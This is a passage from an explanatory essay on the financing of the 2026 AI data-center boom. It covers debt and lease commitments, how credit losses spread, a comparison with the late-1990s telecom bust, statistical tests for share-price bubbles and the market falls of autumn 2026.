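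The $3 trillion is the most the companies could have to pay, with every future payment counted in full no matter when it is due. A lease that costs $5 billion a year for 20 years counts as $100 billion, although at a 5% interest rate it is worth only $62 billion today. Debt figures exclude future interest, so a company that sells $100 billion of 20-year bonds at 5% shows $100 billion on its balance sheet, even though it will pay investors $200 billion in interest and principal. Comparing the $3 trillion with $800 billion of debt therefore makes the commitments look larger than they are, and the Fed itself warned that the two are "not directly comparable".

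The companies also get something for most of the money. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders. An order for chips becomes capex when the chips arrive, so adding it to next year's planned capex would count it twice.

Guarantees for other companies made up only about 4% of the total, or roughly $120 billion. Most of that was a single Nvidia guarantee of up to $105 billion for an Ohio campus owned by the developer SB Energy. Nvidia pays only if a tenant becomes insolvent or misses payments, and the maximum falls over 20 years.

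Even so, if the companies paid the $1 trillion of leases evenly over 15 years, the leases would be worth about $690 billion today at a 5% interest rate, enough to nearly double the recorded debt. The ECB calls such promises "debt-like in economic terms", and for leases this seems right. A company that has signed a 15-year lease must keep paying rent even if AI revenue disappoints, just as a borrower must keep paying interest on a bond.

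### Strong borrowers and weak ones

The largest companies can afford much more debt than they have. At 5% interest, the $800 billion would cost $40 billion a year. Alphabet alone made $40.6 billion in operating profit in the third quarter, up 30% from a year earlier. Evercore noted in February that the hyperscalers together held more debt than cash, but that their debt was below that of the median S&P 500 company. According to the ECB, rating agencies often give them AA− or better, while most euro area companies are rated between A and BBB.

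Investors have also bought a huge amount of new debt without demanding much more interest. Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026) reported that the extra yield on investment-grade company bonds over US government bonds changed little between the Fed's spring and autumn reports and remained below its long-run median. Almost a third of new bonds came from advanced computing, so this suggests strong demand. However, the hyperscalers' own bonds have done less well than other companies' bonds, and the ECB warned that the hyperscalers' ratings may rest on revenue forecasts that prove wrong.

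Apollo economist Slok (2026) argues that this boom is safer because of who is lending. Pension funds and insurers provide much of the money, and they don't have depositors who can withdraw it overnight. He says a pension fund with obligations 20 years away is a better lender for a 20-year data center than a bank is.

That is a good argument for Hyperion, where the $27 billion pays for buildings, power and cooling. It is much weaker for chips, which make up most of the cost of an AI data center and may earn little after four or five years. Even an insurer that can wait 20 years loses money if its collateral is worthless after six. The ECB lists loans that outlast the assets they paid for among its worrying features.

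Oracle has less room for error than the other four. Its free cash flow was already negative in late 2025, and it relies heavily on OpenAI's promises to pay. Alphabet's advertising profits could cover the loss of a large customer, but Oracle's other businesses are much smaller than Google Search.

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are weaker still, because they have little other business to fall back on. Private developers may depend on a single building and one tenant. These borrowers can raise debt on a stronger company's credit if that company signs a lease or guarantee. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and other private lenders held the riskier parts of the resulting debt. These lenders include business development companies, which are funds that lend to smaller businesses and often raise money from individual investors.

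### How a shareholder's loss becomes a lender's loss

In the earlier example, a company bought $100 million of servers, charged customers $40 million a year and spent $10 million a year on running costs. Suppose one owner pays cash for the servers, while another borrows $80 million at 10% and repays it in five equal yearly payments of $21.1 million. The table shows how much each owner has left per year before tax, in millions of dollars.

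| Customers pay | Owner without a loan | Owner with the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 8.9 |
| 35 | 25 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 20 | −1.1 |

When revenue falls by a quarter, to $30 million a year, the cash buyer gets back its $100 million over five years. Its shareholders lose the return they could have earned elsewhere, but nobody defaults. The borrower, however, can't make its payments. If the lender takes over the servers and keeps $20 million a year of that revenue, it recovers about $76 million in present value, a 5% loss on its loan. If revenue falls to $20 million a year, the lender recovers $38 million and loses more than half.

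Losses could start with an AI lab whose customers spend less than it expected. The lab misses payments to a neocloud, which then can't pay its lenders or the developer that owns the building. The developer's lenders lose money too, unless a stronger company, such as Nvidia or a hyperscaler, has guaranteed the rent or the loan and must cover the loss. The Fed therefore warned that large technology companies may have to absorb losses from weaker ones, and that their exposure is greater than their balance sheets suggest.

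Higher borrowing costs can then spread to projects that are still healthy. Barr said that complicated financing makes sell-offs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". A lender that can't tell which funds hold the bad loans may refuse to lend to any of them. Yicai reported that in the autumn, business development companies were already limiting investor withdrawals, and more money was leaving them than coming in. The Fed's figures do not show that AI loans caused this, but such funds would struggle to replace lenders who pulled out.

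Debt can also spread losses beyond the stock market, a risk the ECB raised in its November review, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). European investors are exposed as well. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ECB warned in May that private credit could become a bigger risk for euro area financial institutions if AI produced less cash than expected.

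Strong companies would come under pressure more slowly. As their leases begin, the liabilities move onto their balance sheets whether or not revenue has arrived. Suppose a company has $100 billion of debt and $100 billion of yearly operating profit. If $60 billion of leases begin while profit falls to $75 billion, its debt including leases rises from one year's profit to more than two years' profit, without any new borrowing. The ECB expects ratings to worsen in such a case.

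Lichtenberg compares this with Citigroup, which in December 2007 took back $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had kept off its balance sheet. Those vehicles relied on constantly renewing short-term loans, and failed when lenders stopped renewing them. Hyperion's bonds run until 2049, so its lenders cannot demand their money back in a panic. A credit problem in AI would therefore probably develop over several years rather than a few weeks, as leases began, loans matured and chips lost value.

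### What higher interest rates add

Interest rates were rising in late 2026, after energy prices had pushed up inflation. The ECB reported that major central banks were tightening policy and that long-term bond yields had risen considerably. Some Fed officials had raised the possibility of a half-point increase in December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

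For equipment that wears out quickly, a small rise in interest rates matters less than a small fall in revenue. In the server example, raising the loan's interest rate from 10% to 11% adds about $0.5 million to the yearly payment, while a 2% fall in revenue costs the owner more. The rate has a small effect because most of each payment on a short loan goes towards principal, which doesn't change with interest rates.

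Buildings are more sensitive to interest rates because their owners borrow for much longer. If a developer repaid $27 billion over 20 years in equal payments, a rate increase from 6.58% to 7.58% would raise the yearly payment by 8%, from $2.47 billion to $2.66 billion. Borrowers that have already fixed their rates, including the one behind Hyperion, wouldn't pay more until they refinanced. The pressure would be greatest on companies that need new loans soon, starting with weak borrowers whose loans are short. The Federal Reserve's spring *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* also pointed to highly indebted businesses that will soon have to refinance.

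Lenders can lose money even when every borrower pays on time. A 20-year bond that pays 6.58% falls in value by about 10% if new bonds of the same quality pay 7.58%. An insurer that holds the bond to maturity still gets every promised payment, but a fund may have to sell at a loss if its investors want their money back. The Fed noted that such losses can make financial companies lend less. If lending fell, Alphabet could sell more shares or slow its spending, but a developer with a half-finished building and no rent coming in would still need the next loan.

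## How close is the comparison with 1999?

The AI build-out resembles the telecom boom of the late 1990s more than the bubble in internet shares that burst at about the same time, though people who mention "1999" often mean both. Like today's hyperscalers, the telecom companies spent enormous sums on physical capacity before they knew what customers would pay for it. The hyperscalers are far more profitable than the telecom companies were and can hardly keep up with demand, whereas most of the telecom capacity sat idle. But the hyperscalers are also spending more relative to the economy, and most of their money goes to equipment that loses its value much sooner.

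### The share bubble and the telecom boom

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, rose 86% in 1999, peaked in March 2000 and had lost 78% of its value by October 2002. Many of its internet companies, known as dotcoms, had never made a profit and owned little besides office equipment and a brand. Shareholders in sound companies lost money too, because they had paid too much. Microsoft made a profit every year, yet its share price did not pass its 1999 peak until 2016.

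Telecom shares were overpriced too, but telecom companies also misallocated capital by spending it on cables and equipment that never earned back their cost. The telecom boom is therefore the better guide to what can go wrong with capital spending.

The European Central Bank's November review warned that a wave of large share offerings could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). In 1999 more than 400 companies listed in the US, and their shares rose about 70% on average on the first day. The offerings of 2026 were fewer and much larger. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offering price, and its revenue in the previous quarter was $16.8 billion, far more than that of any newly listed dotcom. Revenue that high weakens this part of the bank's comparison with the dotcom bubble, though it doesn't make a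 share price fair.

### How the telecom boom grew

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that understanding either requires looking at the changes in regulation and technology at the time, which made market forecasts very uncertain and, as it turned out, very inaccurate.

The main change in regulation was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let local, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets. New companies rushed in. Qwest, Level 3, Williams and Global Crossing all built long-distance fiber networks, often between the same cities. Even if each company's plan was reasonable on its own, the total was too much. If customers need 100 units of capacity and five companies each build enough to serve 40% of the market, together they build 200 units.

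Builders also believed that demand was growing far faster than it was. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, told analysts that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, and took this as proof that the fiber supply could not keep up. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, checked the claim against what data existed. His paper *Internet growth* found that US traffic had grown that fast only briefly, in 1995 and 1996, and had since roughly doubled each year.

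Traffic that doubles every three months grows 256-fold in two years, while traffic that doubles every year grows fourfold. A company that built for the faster rate but got the slower one would therefore have 64 times the capacity it needed after two years. Odlyzko calculated that if the faster rate had held from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million internet users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock, though most had modems that could carry no more than 28,000 bits per second.

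The false figure seems to have come partly from confusing capacity with use. Odlyzko (2010) wrote in messages to a mailing list for network operators that executives at UUNet, one of the largest internet carriers, had mostly spoken of their own network's capacity doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko noted that a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998 instead cited UUNet for the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days.

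Equipment makers helped pay for the networks. By 2000, Lucent, the largest in the US, had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. Many of those customers were new carriers that could not have borrowed as much from a bank.

### How it failed

While companies were laying more fiber, engineers were learning to send far more data through each strand. In the mid-1990s, a long-distance fiber typically carried one signal of 2.5 gigabits per second. By 2000, equipment makers sold systems that sent 80 signals of 10 gigabits per second down a single fiber, each in a different color of light, which gave it 320 times the capacity.

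Capacity on a link between Switzerland and the US grew much faster than traffic. The link, used by the Swiss academic network SWITCH, was extremely congested in November 1998, when it had a capacity of 8 megabits. Two years later it had 310 megabits, 39 times as much, while traffic had grown about 3.5-fold. Odlyzko found that tripling the capacity produced only a brief spurt in traffic. Between May 1996 and February 2001, capacity grew by 165% a year and traffic by a steady 88%, so the share of capacity in use fell by about 80%.

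That is only one academic link, but Odlyzko thought utilization was falling generally. He also thought this was partly deliberate, because people who can afford spare capacity buy it to get faster responses. After the crash, estimates of the share of US long-distance fiber in use were usually below 5%. That low share exaggerates the waste, because adding strands to an open trench costs little compared with digging it.

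Once a network exists, carrying more traffic costs its owner almost nothing, so owners with empty fiber cut prices to win customers. Suppose a company borrows $800 million at 10% to build a $1 billion network. It owes $80 million a year in interest and spends another $50 million running the network. If competition lowers its revenue to $90 million, it has only $40 million left for interest and goes bankrupt.

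The bankruptcy removes the debt but leaves the fiber in place. If a new owner buys the network for $200 million, the same $40 million is a 20% return. The new owner can cut prices until revenue is $70 million and still earn 10%, which hurts rivals that owe money on networks they built at full cost. Something close to this happened at Global Crossing, which filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

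WorldCom, which owned UUNet and had committed a huge accounting fraud, failed in July 2002 in what was then the largest US bankruptcy. Noam (2006) estimated that the industry owed over $1 trillion worldwide and that its shares had lost $4 trillion in value. Capital investment halved, the equipment makers collapsed, and the industry stabilized only in 2004. The slump went well beyond telecom. Adjusted for inflation, US business investment in computers, communications equipment and software grew by an average of 24% a year between 1995 and 2000, then shrank by nearly 11% in 2001.

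### Then and now

| Measure | Telecom boom | AI build-out in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending as a share of US GDP | 1.1% a year on average, 1996-2003 | about 2.5% |
| Builders' profits | many new carriers had none | very large, but spending now exceeds operating cash |
| Debt | over $1 trillion worldwide | over $1.1 trillion of public debt, plus commitments |
| Use of capacity | most fiber unlit after the crash | shortage |
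| Growth of demand | about 100% a year in traffic | 56% a year in revenue at the three largest cloud businesses |
| Customers | many, often living on investors' money | a few very large ones |
| Suppliers' support for customers | Lucent: about a quarter of yearly sales | Nvidia: up to about a third of yearly sales |
| Life of the assets | decades for fiber | about six years or less for most of the cost |
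| Share prices | Nasdaq up 86% in 1999 | high, but expected profits have risen too |

The figure for Nvidia is the sum of its $118 billion of maximum guarantees and its $32 billion of neocloud commitments, so it is too high if the two overlap. Nvidia may never have to pay most of that, and it earns far more than Lucent did. The EconoTimes article *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) reports that chipmakers are funding their expansion internally while data center builders borrow more. So the suppliers look stronger than suppliers did in 2000.

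The customers are harder to compare. Two AI labs account for about a third of AWS's backlog, and no telecom network is known to have relied so heavily on two customers. But having many customers protected the carriers less than it seemed, because many of those customers were dotcoms and new carriers that depended on the same investors and ran out of money together. Anthropic can at least cover its current computing bill from its sales, but OpenAI can't, which makes it more like a dotcom.

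### A larger share of the economy

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts US spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment in them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, and finds that it has already passed the telecom boom. The Fed's November report was a little more cautious, concluding from companies' cash payments for capital spending that the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom cycle, 财联社 reported.

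*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, gives the 1.1% average for telecom. That average includes the weak years after the crash, so spending peaked above 1.1% of GDP. But eight years at 1.1% add up to 8.8% of one year's GDP, and AI spending would reach that total in three and a half years at its current rate.

In Van Nieuwerburgh's central scenario, AI investment averages 3.63% of GDP from 2025 to 2032 and totals $10.3 trillion. That would be a larger share of GDP than the 2.24% invested in railroads between 1870 and 1890. But he has acknowledged that the historical figures are measured on different bases and that the railroad figure excludes locomotives and rolling stock, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The scenario also requires spending to rise well above today's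 level, even though it assumes that builders never complete 227 of the 527 gigawatts of capacity it considers.

In August, Apollo's Torsten Slok noted that housing had peaked at 6.6% of GDP during its boom, more than twice the share that data centers were taking, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). On size alone, the AI boom is between the telecom and housing booms.

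A bust might still hurt US output less than these shares suggest, because so much of the equipment is imported. Furman used the Fed's model of the economy to estimate the build-out's effect, assuming that 75% of the extra investment was imported. He found that the build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% after including the extra household spending that came from higher stock prices. If both the build-out and the stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is not a recession.

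Furman warns that this is just one model. He also finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023-24 to 16.1%. If AI spending dropped, this other investment would already be weak, though lower interest rates might help it recover.

### Profits, while they last

In November 2025 Fed governor Philip Jefferson said AI shares posed less of a threat than the dotcoms because the activity was concentrated "among established firms with actual earnings" (Roland, 2025, *US Fed Gov. Jefferson says AI stock swings pose less threat*). John Williams, president of the New York Fed, made a similar argument in August 2026. He did not see "a bubble kind of situation", and borrowing worried him less because companies with high earnings were managing it.

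The hyperscalers' income from other businesses is a major difference from the telecom boom. A new carrier with no other business failed as soon as its network fell short of expectations, while Alphabet could lose money on data centers for years and pay for them with advertising revenue. But that advantage has shrunk since Jefferson spoke. According to Yicai's Chinese account, the Fed's November 2026 report found that strong cash flow had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow for a comparable level of investment "at least until this year". Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five companies' combined capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time.

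Their debts are still smaller than the telecom industry's were, relative to the economy. Telecom's $1 trillion of debt equaled about a tenth of US GDP in 2000, while the $1.1 trillion of outstanding public debt for advanced computing equals about 3% of GDP today. Adding the $3 trillion of commitments that the Fed counted brings the total to about 12%, though commitments are less of a burden than debt. They are worrying mainly because they have grown so fast.

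Profits also support share prices more than they did in 1999. According to Yicai, US share prices fell relative to expected earnings over the past year because earnings forecasts rose, though they are still high by historical standards. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half.

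### Can a shortage turn into a glut?

Scarce capacity is the best reason to think AI is different from 1999. Level 3 could only assert that demand was outrunning supply, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet report fast-growing revenue from customers who are waiting for more capacity.

The Swiss link shows why this can't be relied on for long. It was badly congested in 1998 but had ample room two years later, because capacity grew faster than traffic, which kept nearly doubling every year. AI capacity probably can't multiply by 39 in two years, because data centers need chips and electricity that are in short supply. But suppliers respond to shortages, as Nvidia is doing with its $390 billion of supply commitments.

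It is also easy to repeat the UUNet mistake by treating Nvidia's sales as a measure of how much computing people use. A short burst of growth is also a poor basis for a long-term forecast. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and another year like that would bring it to more than $200 billion a quarter, almost twice the current combined revenue of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud.

### Chips lose value sooner, but so does a glut

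In Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is computing equipment. Only the remaining third, for buildings and power, lasts about as long as fiber. If all $840 billion were split this way, spending on long-lived assets would equal about 0.8% of GDP, less than the 1.1% average for telecom. A crash would then leave less that people could still use in 2040, relative to the size of the economy.

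Fiber's advantage was smaller for the companies that paid for it than for the public. Odlyzko noted that carriers sold capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts, but a customer whose traffic doubled every year would need eight times as much capacity after three years and would have little reason to keep the old link. He concluded that such a contract was useful for only about three years and that buyers should spread its cost over that period. Michael Burry makes much the same complaint about AI chips.

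A glut also ends sooner when equipment has a short life. Suppose an industry has twice the capacity it needs, demand grows 15% a year, and nobody builds anything more. If the capacity is fiber, demand catches up in about five years. If it is chips that last six years, and a sixth of them retire each year, demand catches up in about two. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because most AI chips are new and fewer of them would retire in the first few years.

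In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko expected the fiber glut to last a long time. If customers use 5% of the capacity and their traffic doubles every year, they need more than four years to fill the rest. If better equipment meanwhile raises each strand's capacity tenfold, they need more than three additional years.

So AI companies could recover from overbuilding faster than the carriers did, but the chips they had already bought would lose much of their value before then. Chipmakers would suffer most during those two years, because in the example nobody orders chips. Roughly the same thing happened to the telecom equipment makers when their customers had too much equipment and stopped buying.

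### Useful networks, ruined builders

The fiber later provided cheap connections for online video, social media and cloud computing. Traffic that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. Croucher (2026) writes in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that demand eventually caught up with the networks, but many of the companies that built them failed before they could benefit. Internet users, companies such as Google and Netflix, and investors who bought the networks after the crash gained instead.

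An investor can therefore be right about a technology and still lose everything. Level 3's executives correctly predicted that people would need enormous amounts of bandwidth, but misjudged when they would need it and what it would sell for. The ECB applies the same reasoning to AI, warning, as Croucher reports, that a debt-fueled boom could end in overbuilding, wasted capital and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy. The bank also concedes that the hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations.

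Denník Štandard's *Is the AI Boom Heading for a Dotcom-Style Bust?* describes a similar pattern that the Bank for International Settlements found in earlier booms. A genuine breakthrough attracts more capital than it can repay, and investment then falls sharply. This usefully describes how booms fail, but a list of booms that burst can't show how likely the next one is to burst.

### Does the lesson fit companies that use what they build?

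Telecom carriers sold capacity, while Google and Netflix used it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft do both, so they could lose as builders but gain as users.

In the earlier server example, a company spends $100 million on servers, charges customers $40 million a year, and has $30 million a year in running costs and depreciation. Suppose a second company buys the same servers but uses half for its own advertising business, where they bring in $20 million a year, and rents out the other half for $20 million a year. Suppose also that the market price of computing then falls by half.

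| | Revenue before | Revenue after | Yearly profit after, before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents out all its servers | 40 | 20 | −10 |
| Uses half itself | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Uses all of them itself | 40 | 40 | 10 |

*Amounts in millions of dollars.*

A company that uses its servers for its own advertising business is protected when computing gets cheaper, because its advertisers don't pay less. WorldCom also had millions of customers, but it sold them phone calls and internet connections, whose prices fell with the price of capacity.

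The protection has limits. A rival that waited can now rent the same computing at half the price, so even the company that uses all its servers has paid more than it needed to. If cheap computing helps that rival build an equally good product, advertisers may leave and the $20 million will shrink too. The company must also have a use for the servers. If it bought them for cloud customers who never came, moving them to its advertising business might bring in very little.

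The lesson of the telecom boom therefore fits some companies much better than others. Meta built mainly for its own apps, and Alphabet uses much of its equipment for Search and Gemini. Amazon's AI spending goes mostly to AWS, which rents computing to others, though Amazon's other profits would help it survive a fall in prices. Oracle and the neoclouds most resemble the carriers of 1999, since they borrow heavily to build capacity for other companies and need much less of it themselves.

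## Do market prices show a bubble?

Market prices alone can't show whether AI shares are in a bubble, because the answer depends on future cash flows that nobody can observe. Statistical tests on prices up to early 2026 give conflicting results. Share prices fell in autumn 2026, and on December 4 the Nasdaq Composite was about 12% below its October record. These falls have several possible causes.

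### Price, value and the gap between them

Wang and Chen use a standard formula that splits a share's price *P* into two parts:

*P* = *F* + *B*

*F* is the fundamental value, or what the company's future cash flows are worth today given the return investors require. *B* is the bubble component, the extra amount people pay only because they expect to resell at a higher price.

The bubble part of a share price has to keep growing, or nobody would want to hold it. Suppose a share has a fundamental value of $100 but sells for $120, and investors require a 10% return. The extra $20 will never produce any cash, so it has to be worth $22 in a year. If buyers also see a 20% chance that it will vanish within the year, a surviving bubble has to reach $27.50, because 80% of $27.50 is $22. In this example, the bubble has to grow by 37.5% a year while it lasts. Statisticians therefore look for prices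 that rise at an increasing rate.

Investors can see the price *P* but not the bubble *B*, so they estimate the fundamental value *F* and subtract it from *P*. They usually estimate *F* with a discounted cash flow calculation, which adds up the free cash flow expected in each future year, reducing each amount more the later it arrives.

Suppose the market values a company at $350 billion. The company will produce $10 billion of free cash flow next year, and that cash flow will grow quickly until year ten and by 4% a year after that. The table shows the company's fundamental value in billions of dollars.

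| Yearly growth until year ten | Required return 9% | Required return 10% | Required return 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 372 | 304 | 255 |
| 15% | 427 | 347 | 290 |
| 17% | 490 | 396 | 330 |

With 15% growth and a 10% required return, the price is fair. If growth is 13%, the shares cost 15% more than they are worth, and if it is 17%, they are underpriced. Across the whole table, the $350 billion price is anywhere from 37% too high to 29% too low. In the middle case, two-thirds of the value comes from cash the company will earn after year ten, so even several years of good results wouldn't settle the argument.

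Wang and Chen draw on the economist Eugene Fama's point that every test for mispricing also tests the model used to estimate the correct price. If an AI share looks too expensive, either investors or the analyst may have misjudged the company's value.

### What tests for explosive prices have found

Some tests use only price movements, without estimating *F*. Suppose a share has risen $100 above its starting price. In an ordinary market, the best forecast is that it will still be about $100 above that price next month, though news may move it. If the price is growing explosively at 3% a month, the forecast is $103 above the starting price next month and about $106 the month after. The tests estimate this growth rate over many periods and mark the dates when it is too high to be plausibly due to chance.

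In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) found bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the market and in every "Magnificent Seven" stock except Apple (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). Phillips and Shi helped invent the most widely used test for price bubbles.

But a company's fundamental value can also grow faster when a new technology spreads. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated stock markets with no bubble, in which a new technology raised dividend growth for a while before its effect faded. The standard bubble test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of these markets. It raised one in 93% of them when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to the price-dividend ratio.

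Chen and colleagues then tried to remove technology's contribution from the real Nasdaq. They estimated how the index had moved with IT investment, patents and productivity from 2006 to 2019, and used the result to predict its level from 2020 to 2025. The actual index averaged about 17% below the prediction, and the difference showed no explosive growth. A similar calculation for the 1990s showed an explosive episode from December 1999 to March 2000, though the statistical evidence was weak.

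This result shouldn't reassure anyone who doubts that the data centers are a good investment, because IT investment is one of the method's inputs. If companies overbuild, the estimate of what the index is worth goes up. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can affect their measures this way, and don't treat the result as proof that there was no speculation. But they found no explosive episode in the Nasdaq from 2020 to 2025 even without the adjustment.

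In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) address a different weakness, which is that older tests can mistake the wide swings in AI shares for explosive growth. An older test flagged 11 of 12 AI-related companies between 2022 and 2026, while their version flagged six. Their cutoff allows a false alarm about one time in ten, so one of the six could easily be a mistake.

| Study | Nasdaq | Individual companies |
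|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2025 | Explosive | Explosive in six of the seven, all but Apple |
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 to 2025 | Not explosive | After adjustment, explosive only in Tesla and Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells, 2020 to early 2026 | Not explosive | Ongoing episodes in Alphabet and the chipmakers TSMC and Micron, none sustained in Microsoft, Amazon or Apple |

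The first study found signs of a bubble in all of the seven stocks except Apple, while the second found them in only two, including Apple. The results therefore depend heavily on the method and the period.

Correctly detecting an explosive episode in a stock's price doesn't prove that the stock was overpriced. Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's episode from November 2023 to September 2024. Nvidia's shares cost about $18 in January 2023 and $147 in November 2024, two months after the episode supposedly collapsed. The company's sales have since grown greatly, so buyers during the episode may have been right about its future.

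### "Localized bubble dynamics"

In May 2026 Wang and Chen concluded that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They think the leading chip and cloud companies have revenue and scarce products that justify much of their market value. They see more risk in private AI labs with very high valuations, in application companies with thin profits, and in speculative data center projects.

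This judgment rests on other people's research. The paper reviews that research and proposes a study, which had not been carried out. The study would sort companies by their role in AI, estimate each one's fundamental value under several scenarios, and test whether the rest of the price was growing explosively. It would then add measures of hype and payback, and check whether the combination predicted later price falls.

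The completed tests don't match Wang and Chen's map well. Sarkar and Wells found ongoing episodes at large, established companies such as Alphabet and TSMC, where Wang and Chen expected weaker signs of a bubble. But these tests need a long record of market prices. Private labs and unbuilt data centers, where Wang and Chen thought a bubble most likely, have no such record, so the tests could not have found one there.

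Wang and Chen also cite research by Greenwood, Shleifer and You, who found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower the average return. For example, an investment with a 60% chance of gaining half its value and a 40% chance of losing half has an average return of 10%. An investor could therefore think a crash is quite likely and still have good reason to buy.

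### What investors thought in February

Investors reacted differently to the companies' spending plans that winter. Amazon's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading when it announced its $200 billion plan, and Microsoft's fell around 10% after Azure grew slightly less than expected, according to Invezz's *Inside Big Tech’s $700B AI spend in 2026*. Alphabet's shares dropped about 8% during the day but stabilized by the close. Meta also planned to spend far more, yet its shares rose as much as 10% after hours, so investors were evidently not selling simply because a company planned to spend more.

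Edwards reported that 35% of fund managers in Bank of America's February survey wanted companies to improve their cash position instead of increasing capex, up from 26%. As Edwards describes it, the question was about what companies should do with their money. A fund manager could give that answer while thinking the shares were fairly priced, so the survey is better evidence of worry about misallocation than of a bubble.

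Lori Calvasina of RBC Capital Markets saw investors moving from healthy diversification to "outright derisking" that month. She still leaned toward thinking the AI trade "got overdone as opposed to being a bubble".

Evercore's analysts, who had warned about cash flow, thought a bubble would become more likely if more of their warning signs appeared while AI shares kept rising. Something close to that happened before shares fell in the autumn, since Alphabet's free cash flow was already negative when the Nasdaq set its October record.

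In a Federal Reserve survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a risk. They could consider AI a risk because so much of the economy depends on it, without thinking AI shares are overpriced. Share prices may also already reflect some of this widespread worry.

### The falls of autumn 2026

UnHerd (2026) noted in July that the Nasdaq had passed 27,000 in early June and then moved sideways, while most of the Magnificent Seven declined. The index set its record close on October 6.

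On October 29, Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% to $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Its cloud revenue had doubled, but its free cash flow was negative again and its capital spending would rise significantly in 2027. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that AI Mode, the company's AI search tool, was earning less from advertising and holding back growth in Search.

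Estimates of the market value lost that day ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion. Either figure is more than twice Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026, so writing off that year's data centers entirely would explain less than half the loss. Investors had probably also become less confident about Search or about spending in later years.

The largest fall came on November 5, two days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. The Nasdaq lost 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, and Nasdaq 100 companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value. It was the Nasdaq's fifth fall of more than 500 points since mid-October, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026).

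The index fell further in the week of November 20. Nvidia's shares fell more that Friday than they did on December 4. The week after November 20 was Wall Street's strongest in more than a year (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*). Even so, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on track for their worst November since 2008 (Reuters, 2026, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*).

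On December 4, the Nasdaq fell another 2.37% after the news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite at the close |
|---|---|
| October 6 (record) | about 27,600* |
| November 4 | 25,737* |
| November 5 | 24,315* |
| November 20 | below 24,130* |
| November 27 | 24,130 |
| December 3 | 24,773* |
| December 4 | 24,187 |

*Calculated from reported levels and changes.

The Nasdaq was therefore within 1% of its November 5 close a month later, after large swings in both directions.

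In the final week, the Nasdaq rose 0.2%, while the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average each fell by less than 0.1%, based on closing levels from Reuters for November 27 and from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) for December 4. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* instead reports a second straight weekly gain for all three main US indexes.

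### Neoclouds fell furthest

The companies that depend most on borrowed money or on OpenAI had some of the largest falls. The November 5 figures marked with an asterisk are intraday and come from Conlon, Leask and colleagues (2026), *Nasdaq plummets into correction territory, Dow slides more than 1,000 points*.

| Company | November 5 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave (neocloud) | −14%* | −12.2% |
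| Nebius (neocloud) | −17%* | −11.5% |
| Oracle | −9%* | −9.5% |
| AMD (chips) | −17% | −8.0% |
| Broadcom (chips) | −9%* | −7.8% |
| Nvidia (chips) | −9% | −7.8% |
| Microsoft | | more than −3% |
| Alphabet | | more than −2% |
| Amazon | | −1.65% |
| Meta | | slightly down |

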